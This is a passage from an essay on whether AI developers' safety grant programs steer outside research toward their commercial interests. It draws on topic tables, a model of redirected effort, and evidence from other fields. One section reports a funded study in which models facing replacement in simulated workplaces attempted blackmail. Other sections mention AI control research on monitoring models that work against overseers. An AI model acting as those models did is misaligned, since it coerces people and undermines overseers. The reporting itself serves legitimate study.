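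Irving once held a similar view. When he left DeepMind for UK AISI in late 2023, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside a developer, where researchers had access to frontier models and large-scale computing. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders." He argues that some research does go most smoothly inside a company, and that people who work there come to see it as the research that matters. He adds that shared culture and a degree of groupthink further narrow the range of research.

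Irving has experience on both sides, which makes his change of mind more interesting than the usual complaint from outside. He also has a stake in the answer, because Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million for the kind of work he says companies neglect. Resolution's founders concede that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build frontier models. Company researchers could reasonably ask why the next list of theoretical questions would have more effect.

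The value of company advice probably depends on the risk. Irving observes that developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and have safeguards that testers can attack. Company staff know those safeguards best, so their advice on what to test is valuable. There is much less agreement about how people might lose control of AI systems, or whether they will. Daily experience with today's models is a weaker guide to systems that do not exist yet, and company researchers disagree about those systems as much as anyone.

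When UK AISI began to study AI control, no developer had defenses in place against a model that works against its overseers. UK AISI's researchers had to simulate such defenses, with one team designing them and another attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose, though that does not prove that outside research persuaded them. A fund that supported only protections already in use at the companies would have excluded this research when it began.

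Company researchers can also share what they know without choosing the grantees. They can publish the failures they see, comment on a draft topic list, or tell a panel that a proposed experiment will not work on current models. The Alignment Project came close to this when it linked to the developers' lists and let applicants decide whether to use them. An economist could still apply with a question that no company had thought of.

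## Do the chosen problems serve the developers' products?

The lists of safety problems that developers publish, and that UK AISI passed on to its applicants, draw on what company researchers know about their own models. But the people who write the lists work for the companies that sell those models. They may prefer problems whose solutions would improve the product and overlook those whose solutions would cost the company money.

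### What favoring products would look like

Nearly all safety research helps some product, so finding that a company gained from a project it funded proves little. A better test is to compare developers' calls for proposals with those of independent funders. If developers favor their products, their calls should more often name topics that make AI systems more useful, protect the company's reputation or help it with regulators, and less often name topics that threaten revenue.

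Suppose that four out of five of the developers' calls for proposals mention jailbreaks, and so do four out of five calls from independent funders, who have nothing to sell. Then the commercial motive has made no visible difference, even though the topic looks self-interested because jailbreaks embarrass companies.

A topic's name also may not show whether the research would serve the developer's product. A call for research on AI and grief could lead to a study of how a chatbot should comfort someone whose husband has died, or of whether widowed people recover more slowly if they talk to a chatbot every night. The first study would probably improve the product, while the second might give people a reason to stop using it.

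*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the same three benefits (usefulness, reputation and regulation) to predict companies' choices of safety research. Usefulness is the simplest of the three. For example, researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more helpful.

Reputation and regulation can encourage or discourage research. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and give lawmakers a reason to act. If one of its products later deceives someone, the study could also help a court find the company negligent by showing that it knew of the danger. Research on groups of AI agents has a different problem. When agents from several companies cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent the harm.

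### What company researchers published

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in one category. Of these papers, 39% were on better human feedback, 24% on mechanistic interpretability, 13% on robustness and 11% on safety evaluations. One paper was about model organisms, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety or AI control.

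The commercial explanation fits the largest category, human feedback, well because companies use that feedback to make chatbots helpful. It fits the second largest, interpretability, less well. Most customers never notice progress in interpretability, and a company might fear that such progress would bring rules requiring it to explain its models' decisions. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than any general incentive. The commercial explanation also fits honesty research poorly. A model that reliably told the truth would be easier to sell to hospitals and banks, but only 4% of the papers were about honesty.

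The count missed some research because it included a paper only if a company had posted it or employed its first author, and it found many of the papers by searching titles for safety terms. It left out relevant DeepMind work such as Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether agents cooperate. It also could not include unpublished research, which may be common in robustness because a published defense can help attackers.

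Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release and neglect research on how AI products behave and affect people once in use. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research.

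They then searched all the papers for words linked to eight high-risk areas. After dividing credit for papers with authors from several institutions, they found 67 company papers and 217 academic ones, or 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The difference is modest and varies a great deal between areas. The table converts their counts into rates.

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | Academic papers per 1,000 |
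|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is the only area where companies published at a clearly higher rate than universities, and it is also where fixing faults most obviously improves the product. This supports the first part of the test. The evidence goes against the second part, because companies were no less likely than universities to write about copyright or persuasion. Both groups largely ignored these subjects, and none of the papers dealt with addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

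The large gap in medicine may exist simply because several of the universities have medical schools. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability work, so many of the others may have been about building medical or financial tools. Several of the company rates also come from fewer than ten papers.

Both counts measure what researchers published, not what the companies paid outsiders to study. A company might fund outsiders to cover topics its own staff neglect. The counts also end before most of the developers' programs began, and no comparable count appears to exist for 2026. The programs' topic lists are better evidence of what developers want from outsiders.

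### Developers' lists and an independent funder's

Open Philanthropy is a useful comparison because it sells no AI products and has published two large calls for technical safety research. The 2021 call had four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. The 2025 call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, listed 21 areas and marked eight as favorites. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on it in five months. The table compares both calls with the developers' lists.

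| Topic | Developers' calls and fellowships | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | OpenAI 2023, Anthropic 2026 | Yes | Yes, partly a favorite |
| Human feedback and scalable oversight | OpenAI 2023, Anthropic 2026 | Yes | Yes, partly a favorite |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | OpenAI 2023 | No | No |
| Honesty | OpenAI 2023 | Yes | No separate area |
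| Jailbreaks and robustness | OpenAI 2023 and 2026, Anthropic 2026 | No | Favorite |
| AI control | Anthropic 2026 | No | Favorite |
| Model organisms | Anthropic 2026 | No | Favorite, under other names |
| Model welfare | Anthropic 2026 | No | No |
| Multi-agent safety | Google DeepMind 2026 | No | Collusion and hidden messages only |
| Users' mental health and development | OpenAI 2025 and 2026, Anthropic 2026 | No | No |
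| Jobs and the economy | Anthropic 2025 and 2026, OpenAI 2026 | No | No |
| Copyright and legal liability | None | No | No |

The first two rows show why a shared topic is poor evidence of company bias. Twelve of the 23 researchers that Open Philanthropy lists as recipients from its 2021 call worked on interpretability or human feedback. Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). OpenAI named the same subjects in its Superalignment call twenty months later. It may have chosen them for commercial reasons, but a foundation without those reasons had already funded work on them.

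Open Philanthropy's other 2021 choices were less like the companies'. Eight recipients worked on truthful and honest AI, more than on any other research direction. The list of recipients doesn't show how much each received, but the foundation seems to have given honesty a much higher priority than company researchers did.

The foundation's lists were not entirely independent of the developers either. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), in *Interpretability*, explain that Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of the 2021 call. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected most successful proposals to resemble Circuits, a line of research he had led that tries to read small algorithms directly from a model's weights. He thus helped define what an independent funder wanted in terms close to his own work, much as OpenAI's 2023 call began with its own team's paper.

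Open Philanthropy acknowledges a similar bias in its 2025 list towards areas that its grant evaluators know. It also set a high bar for conceptual research and for new "moonshots" on aligning superintelligence. The preference for experiments over theory in company fellowships is therefore not unique to companies.

Both calls were for technical research, and Open Philanthropy had a separate program for AI governance. The developers might look worse compared with funders that have other interests. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, who criticize companies for neglecting the harms that could lead to lawsuits.

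### Grants on users' wellbeing

Developers now fund research on several deployment topics that company researchers and Open Philanthropy's technical calls covered little. Strauss and colleagues found only 22 papers on persuasion and similar behavior in more than five years. OpenAI's mental health call (2025) offered up to $100,000 per project, so the full $2 million would fund at least 20 projects. In 2026 OpenAI added $5 million for research on teenagers, and Anthropic announced $5 million for tests of users' wellbeing. The three calls total $12 million, more than the Superalignment Fast Grants.

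This is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that developers avoid awkward subjects, because protecting users also protects a company's reputation and helps it with regulators. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Such cases give developers a strong commercial reason to learn how to prevent similar harm. Whether a developer funds questions with answers it might not like is a better indication of its motives.

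OpenAI gave nine examples of topics for its mental health grants, and most were about how a chatbot should behave. Researchers could study how people in different cultures express distress, whether safeguards work when users write in slang, what tone suits a teenager, or how to support someone who is grieving. The suggested outputs included datasets and examples of good conversations. OpenAI asked what users with experience of mental illness find harmful, but none of its examples was about whether using a chatbot makes people ill, lonely or dependent. Applicants could propose topics that were not on the list.

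The later call, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), is much closer to the developers' products. It invites studies of how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development, including friendships, self-esteem and time spent with AI. A funded study could find that teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day lose friends. OpenAI also wants research whose results people can trust, whether or not they favor AI companies.

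Other terms of the teen grants serve the company more directly. OpenAI may prefer research that involves ChatGPT, and it considers how well a project complements its own research agenda. A panel of internal experts and advisers reviews the applications. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report and may have to share early findings in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. The preference for ChatGPT also has some value for the public, because it directs the research at OpenAI's own product instead of its competitors'.

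Developers' grants for safety tests carry another risk, which Delaney and colleagues described before these programs existed. A company benefits from tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this, because outsiders who write easier tests may find more companies willing to work with them. Anthropic's wellbeing grants seem open to this problem, since the company chooses the grantees and sells a model they will presumably test. Its promise not to veto or delay their findings helps, but researchers could feel pressure earlier, when they decide how hard to make the test.

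More grant money also doesn't give outsiders the usage records that Strauss and colleagues want companies to share. OpenAI's call for proposals on teens does not promise access to ChatGPT's records, so grantees may have to recruit their own participants and ask them how they use it. Anthropic plans to share more detailed data on AI use and its effects on jobs through an in-house institute, but the company would still decide what to measure.

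### Grants on jobs and taxes

The largest sum is for economics, which many people would not call safety research. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects, more than sixteen times as much as the three wellbeing calls combined. Anthropic plans to give most projects $5–30 million each. It says its earlier economics awards were between $10,000 and $50,000.

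One of the fund's priorities is to compare ways of raising money from AI's economic gains, including taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing and automation. Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing and sells a product that automates work, so an economist with one of these grants could end up making the best available case for taxing the company. This is the clearest example of a developer inviting research that threatens its revenue.

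Other parts of the agenda conflict less with Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic wants to fund experiments on how employers should introduce AI, including whether workers should help design the systems. The results could help workers, but could also help Anthropic's customers get more from its product. Most of the other suggestions are about helping people who lose their jobs, through retraining, longer unemployment benefits, guaranteed work or an unconditional income. None of these suggestions is about whether companies should automate jobs more slowly.

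OpenAI's economic grants are much smaller. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that 14 projects would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. One project pairs the conservative American Enterprise Institute with the liberal Urban Institute to study how AI disrupts the workforce. Other grants went to the Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute, so OpenAI funded groups on both political sides.

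Both companies based their grants on their own policy proposals. Anthropic's fund will test ideas from a policy framework the company published in June 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its grants as support for people who want to test, challenge and build on a policy paper the company published in April. Grantees can reject everything in these documents, but the companies have still decided which ideas get tested first.

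### A jailbreak defense and a blackmail study

Two projects from Anthropic's fellowship show how hard it can be to infer a developer's motive from the research topics it funds. In the first, a fellow developed a method that can block a whole class of new jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of successful attacks. Anthropic used it in its ASL-3 safeguards, which are for models that could give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons.

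The project serves the product in all three ways. It reduces the risk of a scandal, helps Anthropic keep the commitments in its safety policy, and may let the company release a capable model that it would otherwise have to restrict. But jailbreaks were also among the topics Open Philanthropy favored in 2025, so an independent funder might well have paid for research on the same subject.

The two funders wanted somewhat different things from that research. Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find inputs that make AI agents misbehave, especially inputs that could arise in ordinary use. The fellow's method deals with attacks after someone has found them. It suits a company that runs its own model, because the company can watch for attacks and update its filters within hours. It would do little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters out. If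 developers had any influence in this case, it shows in the choice to work on a fix rather than search for more failures.

The second project seems to go against Anthropic's interests. Fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies, including Anthropic, in simulated workplaces where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Some models faced replacement, and others had goals that conflicted with those of the simulated company. Models from different developers behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail.

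Anthropic paid for a study showing that its model might blackmail a customer, and it advertises the result when it recruits new fellows. A company that cared only about sales would probably not fund such a study, and would be even less likely to advertise it. The study also matches Open Philanthropy's interest in agents that misbehave without a deliberate attack.

A commercial explanation is still possible. The fellows tested models from many companies, so the result made blackmail look like an industry-wide problem, which is less damaging to Anthropic than a study of Claude alone would have been. The result may also have strengthened Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. But if both flattering and embarrassing results count as good for a company's reputation, no result could count against this explanation, so predictions made in advance would test it more fairly.

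### The 2024 forecast

Delaney and colleagues identified three topics with few or no papers that companies would probably continue to neglect, and four that companies would probably study somewhat more. The table compares these predictions with the outside research that developers had funded by late 2026.

| Topic | Forecast in 2024 | Developers' outside funding by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Still unattractive, except perhaps to Anthropic | A named area of Anthropic's fellowship |
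| Multi-agent safety | More relevant, but barriers might remain | Google DeepMind's joint call, up to $10M |
| Safety by design | At odds with companies' priorities | No developer's own call, but some money through the Alignment Project |
| AI control | Some growth | A named area of Anthropic's fellowship |
| Honesty | Some growth | On neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 fellowship list |
| Unlearning | Some growth | On neither list |
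| Power-seeking | Some growth, especially if models began to show it | On neither list, though the blackmail study is related |

The forecast was least accurate on model organisms. Two of the best-known projects from Anthropic's fellowship, subliminal learning and the blackmail study, belong to this category. Delaney and colleagues had said Anthropic might be an exception because its researchers pioneered the method. No other developer's call in the table names the topic, so the forecast may have been right about companies in general but too cautious about Anthropic.

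Multi-agent safety is a more complicated case. The forecast noted that DeepMind was already doing relevant work and that senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. It predicted that interest would grow as companies built more agents. By June 2026, when Google DeepMind announced the call, the industry was selling agents widely, and a failure in how they interacted could put customers off. This case is therefore consistent with the theory that companies follow their incentives, since those incentives had changed.

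The forecast came with a warning that neglected topics might progress slowly without money from governments and philanthropists, and the call also fits that warning. Google DeepMind shared the cost with a public agency and two independent philanthropic organizations. It is unclear whether the company would have funded the research alone.

Safety by design means building AI systems that are safe because of how they work, for example with mathematical proofs about their behavior. The forecast has held up well on this topic. The Alignment Project supports one such attempt, LawZero's Scientist AI, but the fund came to it through UK AISI's list and reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the fund but did not ask for such work in their own programs.

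Honesty was one of four topics that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow. They thought it would be "extremely valuable" to companies because it would make products more useful. Honesty was on OpenAI's open list in 2023, but by 2026 neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's fellowship named it as an area. The companies may have moved this research in-house to keep an advantage over competitors, a possibility Delaney and colleagues mentioned. If so, the developers' calls omit honesty because the companies consider the research too valuable to share, and the calls understate how much the companies care about it.

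The forecast was about research by the companies' own staff, so grants test it only indirectly. Even so, commercial incentives were a mediocre guide to what developers would fund. Predictions based on them were right about control and safety by design, wrong about model organisms at Anthropic, and apparently wrong about honesty and unlearning.

### Commercial interest, shared beliefs or expertise

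Shared beliefs explain the core technical topics better than commercial interest does. People who see the danger the same way tend to choose the same problems, regardless of who pays them. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy described its fear that AI systems more capable than people would acquire bad objectives and take power, and it asked applicants to explain how their projects would make that less likely. OpenAI's Superalignment team started from a similar fear and arrived at similar topics.

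Strauss and colleagues list beliefs about existential risk, along with commercial incentives, among the causes of the gaps they found. They think these beliefs have drawn attention away from harms that are already happening. Someone who expects AI systems to become uncontrollable would say the attention is in the right place. Under either view, moving the choice of topics from companies to a foundation with the same beliefs would change little.

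Company researchers' expertise explains some of the remaining differences. OpenAI included weak-to-strong generalization in its call for proposals because its team had just invented a way to study it. Only Anthropic names model welfare, which has no obvious use in a product and could one day limit what a company may do with its models. Its inclusion probably reflects the interests of Anthropic's staff.

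Commercial interest is most visible in the grants on mental health, teenagers and jobs. Developers face lawsuits, worried parents and possible new laws on these subjects. Open Philanthropy faces none of these pressures, and its technical calls omit the subjects. Critics accused companies of ignoring these subjects, among others. The commercial motive seems to have pushed developers towards a real gap, so self-interest alone is not a reason to distrust a company's choice of topic.

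Commercial interest may also narrow the questions within a topic. Most of the questions on OpenAI's first mental health list were about how to improve a chatbot's responses, and Anthropic's economic agenda deals more with cushioning job losses than with preventing them. Copyright and legal liability are missing from every developer's list in the table. They are also missing from Open Philanthropy's technical calls, so their absence does not show that commercial interest kept them out, though a company has an obvious reason not to fund research on them.

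On the two-part test, developers name more topics that protect their reputation and help them with regulators than Open Philanthropy does. There is little sign that they name fewer topics that threaten revenue, partly because Open Philanthropy's technical calls name almost none. The teen grants could provide better evidence. OpenAI may see early findings in early 2027, before the public does. If some suggest that heavy ChatGPT use harms teenagers, and OpenAI then pays for a larger study of the same question, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for that choice.

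## How much research effort a grant program redirects

A developer's choice of problems matters only to the extent that it changes what researchers study. If OpenAI's grants on teenagers all went to researchers already studying teenagers and chatbots with other funding, OpenAI's list of problems would have had very little effect, however self-interested it was. No developer appears to have published the data needed to measure this effect, so any estimate depends on assumptions. A simple model shows which assumptions matter most.

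### A simple model

Let E be the research time that a program pays for, in person-years (one person working full-time for a year). The model divides E according to what the researchers would have done without the program:

- a share p would have gone to the same problem anyway
- a share q would have gone to another safety problem
- a share r would have gone to work outside safety

The three shares add up to 1, and the two quantities of interest are:

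redirected effort = q × E

added effort = r × E

In the first section's example, Ana belongs to p, Ben to q and Clara to r.

Suppose a program spends $10 million and a person-year costs $150,000, the amount OpenAI offered for a one-year graduate fellowship in 2023. The program then pays for about 67 person-years. If 40% of them go to work that would have happened anyway, 30% are redirected effort and 30% are added effort, the split is about 27, 20 and 20 person-years. The program spends $500,000 per redirected person-year, because its budget also pays for the other 47.

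The shares are assumptions, and so are those in the other rows of this table. The figures are person-years from the same $10 million.

| Who wins the grants | p | q | r | Unchanged | Redirected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture above | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Mostly specialists with their own plans | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47 | 13 | 7 |
| Mostly safety researchers short of money | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13 | 40 | 13 |
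| Mostly newcomers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 7 | 13 | 47 |

The same budget redirects three times as much effort in the third row as in the second or fourth. The results also depend on the cost of a person-year, which might be $300,000 at a university laboratory with senior staff and overheads. That would halve every figure in the last three columns.

As with Ana's grant, the unchanged share can free other funders' money. If half of the 27 unchanged person-years already had a willing funder, that funder now has $2 million left, which could pay for 13 person-years of research on problems the developer never listed.

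The size of q also depends on how finely one divides safety into problems. A researcher who switches from one interpretability method to another has changed problems under a fine division but not under a coarse one. Ben's move from agent collusion to lie detection counts as a change under both. Two people who agree on every fact about a program could therefore report different amounts of redirected effort, unless they first agree on a list of problems.

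### Applying the model to Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic's fellowship has paid for about as much research time as the example. Two hundred fellows working four months each come to about 67 person-years. At the stipend and computing rates Anthropic offered in 2026, each fellow would cost about $127,000, or roughly $25 million for all 200. The actual cost is probably lower because early stipends were lower, although some fellows stayed longer than four months and the estimate excludes mentors' time.

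At those rates a person-year costs $380,000, more than twice the $150,000 in the example. Computing accounts for nearly half of it.

Many fellows are new to safety, so r may be high. With p at 0.1, q at 0.3 and r at 0.6, the program would have redirected 20 person-years and added 40. But some newcomers would have entered safety anyway. A physicist who would otherwise have joined a university group working on agent collusion counts toward q, even if she has never published a safety paper. As AI safety becomes better known, more applicants will probably be in her position. The fellowship could then add less effort and redirect more, even if it kept admitting people with the same qualifications.

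Some of the fellowship's newer tracks cover work other than safety, so E should count only the safety fellows, and Anthropic has not published how many there are. The formula also leaves out the safety research lost when someone who would have studied safety instead spends four months building training tasks to improve Claude's abilities.

Funders announced about $78 million in total for the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project, Google DeepMind's joint call and the three calls on users' wellbeing and development. At $150,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 520 person-years, or nearly 600 with the fellows. If q is between 0.2 and 0.6, as in the table, a very rough estimate is that the programs redirect 120 to 350 person-years, equivalent to 30 to 90 people working for four years. The developers' own money has redirected less, because the total includes money from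 governments and foundations and the funders have not yet awarded all of it.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the time that a program pays for, so it leaves out the work of rejected applicants. If each of the 1,000 or more entries to OpenAI's mental health call took three working days, applicants spent about 12 person-years writing them, compared with the about 13 person-years that the $2 million on offer would fund.

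Some of that work may have lasting effects. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, a study of a Swiss funding program, found that scientists who entered the competition went on to publish more, broaden their knowledge and gain collaborators, whether or not they won. The abstract does not report whether they changed topics, but it is easier to continue working on a subject after learning it and meeting others in the field. If one in 20 of OpenAI's unsuccessful applicants later spent six months on their proposed topic, their work would total about 25 person-years, nearly twice what the grants paid for.

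A grant can also attract other money. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) describes university departments that top up a small company grant until it covers a full PhD scholarship. If a company pays for one year of a four-year doctorate and the department pays for the rest, the model counts one year, but the company may have influenced the topic for all four. Kirkham argues that universities should ban such matching and instead charge a heavy overhead on industry grants to fund other academics' research that has no link to industry. The paper is an opinion piece and does not estimate how common matching is.

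Doctoral students extend the effect. A professor who wins a grant on scalable oversight may train two students in it, and they may later teach it to their own students. Counting only the professor's funded time misses this influence, which would take many years to observe.

Companies also influence research by producing tools and papers that others build on. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing. Eighty-seven used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. Most of the models, datasets and earlier best results from 2022 that the papers cited had a company author, compared with about 13% of the field's papers that year. Many of the researchers behind the 100 papers may never have received a company grant.

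Research on one problem can help with another, so redirection does less harm than the model predicts. According to lecture slides from NBER, an American economics research organization, half of the patents resulting from extra government money for medical research concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. If safety research works similarly, Ben's lie detector might eventually help somebody detect collusion between agents.

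Fellows could do more safety research in later jobs than during the fellowship. If half of the 200 fellows each spent three more years on safety because of the program, they would contribute 300 person-years, more than four times the 67 that the fellowship funds. But over a third of past fellows joined Anthropic, and their later work is no longer external research.

### The price of changing an established scientist's direction

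Most evidence on how much funding changes what scientists study comes from outside AI. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. NIH runs large open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also publishes calls for proposals on specific subjects, with money set aside for them, much as AI developers do.

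Myers started with about 140,000 scientists who could have applied to these calls, and paired scientists with calls to produce 20.2 million combinations. For each pair, he compared three things:

1. whether the scientist applied, which happened in about one pair in 1,800
2. how much money the call offered
3. how similar the call's text was to the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives high scores to documents that share rare topics

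If scientists are more likely to apply to a call that is close to their past work or offers more money, comparing the two effects shows how much money makes up for a given change of direction. Myers also estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect, since larger grants attract more applicants, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

Myers estimated that NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding (award size multiplied by the chance of getting it) to make a scientist willing to move one standard deviation further from past work. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

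One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that team, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, which most people outside virology would consider the same kind of work.

The similarity of scientists' work to a call's topic mattered much more than money in their decisions to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore attracts mainly people who already work near its topic. In the model, this suggests a high p, or a q made up largely of short moves.

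Myers also found signs that the scientists who pursued targeted calls were more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost. A developer that runs an open call on a popular topic may get good work from people who needed little persuasion to work on it.

Even when a call changes a scientist's direction, the change may not last. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation*, an American advocacy group's summary of the study, reports that many scientists returned to their main interests once the targeted grant ended. If AI safety researchers do the same, a two-year grant redirects only about two years of a researcher's work.

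#### Does the price apply to AI safety?

If it takes an extra $1 million a year for a senior scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation, a $10 million program could pay for ten scientist-years of such shifts. That is half of the 20 redirected person-years in the earlier example, although more people would move because a senior scientist usually brings a laboratory along. The largest Fast Grants paid about this much, at $2 million for up to two years.

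Redirecting researchers probably takes less money in AI safety than in biomedicine. A biomedical laboratory may own machines that cost more than $100,000 each, some of which are useless for other topics. A researcher who moves from robustness to interpretability can usually keep the same computers and much of the same code. The NIH scientists could also return to large open competitions if they disliked a call, while a safety researcher may have only a few possible funders. Ben changed problems because nobody would fund his first choice, and an ordinary grant was enough to move him.

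NIH's calls may also have been unusually hard to fill. Staff told Myers that they wrote calls to cover gaps in NIH's portfolio, so the topics were often ones scientists had avoided. Developers' lists of topics include interpretability and other subjects that many researchers already like. A company would probably have to pay much more to attract people to a subject that few find interesting or that would do little for their careers.

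The study's comparison of winners and losers uses applications mostly from around 2004, and there appears to be no comparable estimate for AI researchers. Myers's figure is best treated as a warning that a published list alone does not greatly change what established researchers work on, and it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular AI safety grant.

### Why newcomers may be cheaper to steer

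An established professor has a reputation in one subject, students partway through their doctorates, and years of knowledge that may be worth less in another. Changing subjects means giving up some of this. A graduate who has not yet chosen a research topic gives up almost nothing, and even a modest stipend may be more than any other offer they have. Someone with one year of publications on a topic also loses less by leaving it than someone with 20 years of them.

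Early money can also lead to later opportunities. For *The ‘snowball effect’*, Mitchell and McCambridge (2021) interviewed seven alcohol researchers who had received industry funding early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. The grants were usually small, and some supported new ideas that were at too early a stage for the larger public funders. One researcher said that without an early grant "my career would have looked very different." None reported any interference in the research that industry funded.

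The first grant often led to further contact with the industry. Colleagues who knew about it proposed joint applications to the same funders, and industry groups offered more money outside open calls. Industry bodies invited five of the seven researchers to advise them, and all five accepted. Some then helped decide which other researchers got funding. So a sponsor with no say over a project may still influence a researcher's later choices through the people they meet.

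This evidence is limited because Mitchell and McCambridge chose these seven from a larger set of interviews for having taken industry money early, and because the researchers were recalling events from up to about 50 years before. All seven also received money from governments or charities later, so the industry did not capture their careers completely. Several suffered for the connection when colleagues came to distrust industry money. A young safety researcher with a company fellowship could face the same problem if the company's reputation declined.

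AI fellowships could have a stronger influence than these grants. The alcohol researchers mostly wrote their own proposals and had little contact with the sponsor during the project, while an Anthropic fellow chooses from ideas proposed by company researchers and works with one of those researchers. On the other hand, AI safety skills transfer easily between topics, so a fellow who learns to run experiments on language models can use the same methods on another problem a year later.

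A grant program can easily influence what people work on without redirecting much existing effort, because newcomers add effort to the field. But if a company adds ten people to interpretability and none to agent collusion, it changes the balance of the field even though nobody leaves collusion research. A complete account would therefore record both how much effort a program added and which topics it went to.

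### What corporate money did in other fields

Research on health shows that companies fund topics they can use. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review, led by Alice Fabbri, that found 36 studies of how corporate sponsors influence research topics. The sponsors included tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies.

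Nineteen of the studies compared research topics by source of funding and found that industry tended to favor products and activities that companies could sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices. Food companies funded studies of single nutrients more often than studies of whole diets, and a company can advertise that its product contains a particular nutrient. In a related study of research funded by food companies, over 40% of the projects were about physical activity. Only two companies, one of them Coca-Cola, had disclosed enough to analyze, and a focus on exercise draws attention away from sugary drinks.

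Seven more studies used internal industry documents, which showed companies promoting topics that supported their policy positions or protected them from lawsuits. The last ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should influence research agendas, though those who accepted its money were generally more comfortable with that influence.

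These findings are much stronger evidence of what companies fund than of whether the funding changes anyone's work. A drug company might persuade a scientist to leave prevention research for drug trials, or it might fund one who was already running them. A comparison of funded papers would look the same either way, so the 19 studies can't separate the model's p from its q.

Surveys and interviews only partly solve the problem because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes, researchers may overlook outside influences on their own agendas. The paper also cites conflicting earlier findings. Some authors found that industry ties skewed university research, while others found no significant effect.

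The tobacco industry is the best-documented case of a funder deliberately steering research. By 1986 its Council for Tobacco Research had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the council moved money from the health effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer. Much of the research was good, and readers could not have told from a grantee's paper why the council preferred that topic. Litigation in the 1990s made the motive public.

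Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies have a similar influence on the study of AI ethics, whether or not they intend to. To measure the companies' financial reach, they looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Their list of companies included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table covers only professors whose funding they could establish.

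| Professors | Direct funding from a large technology company | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All of computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

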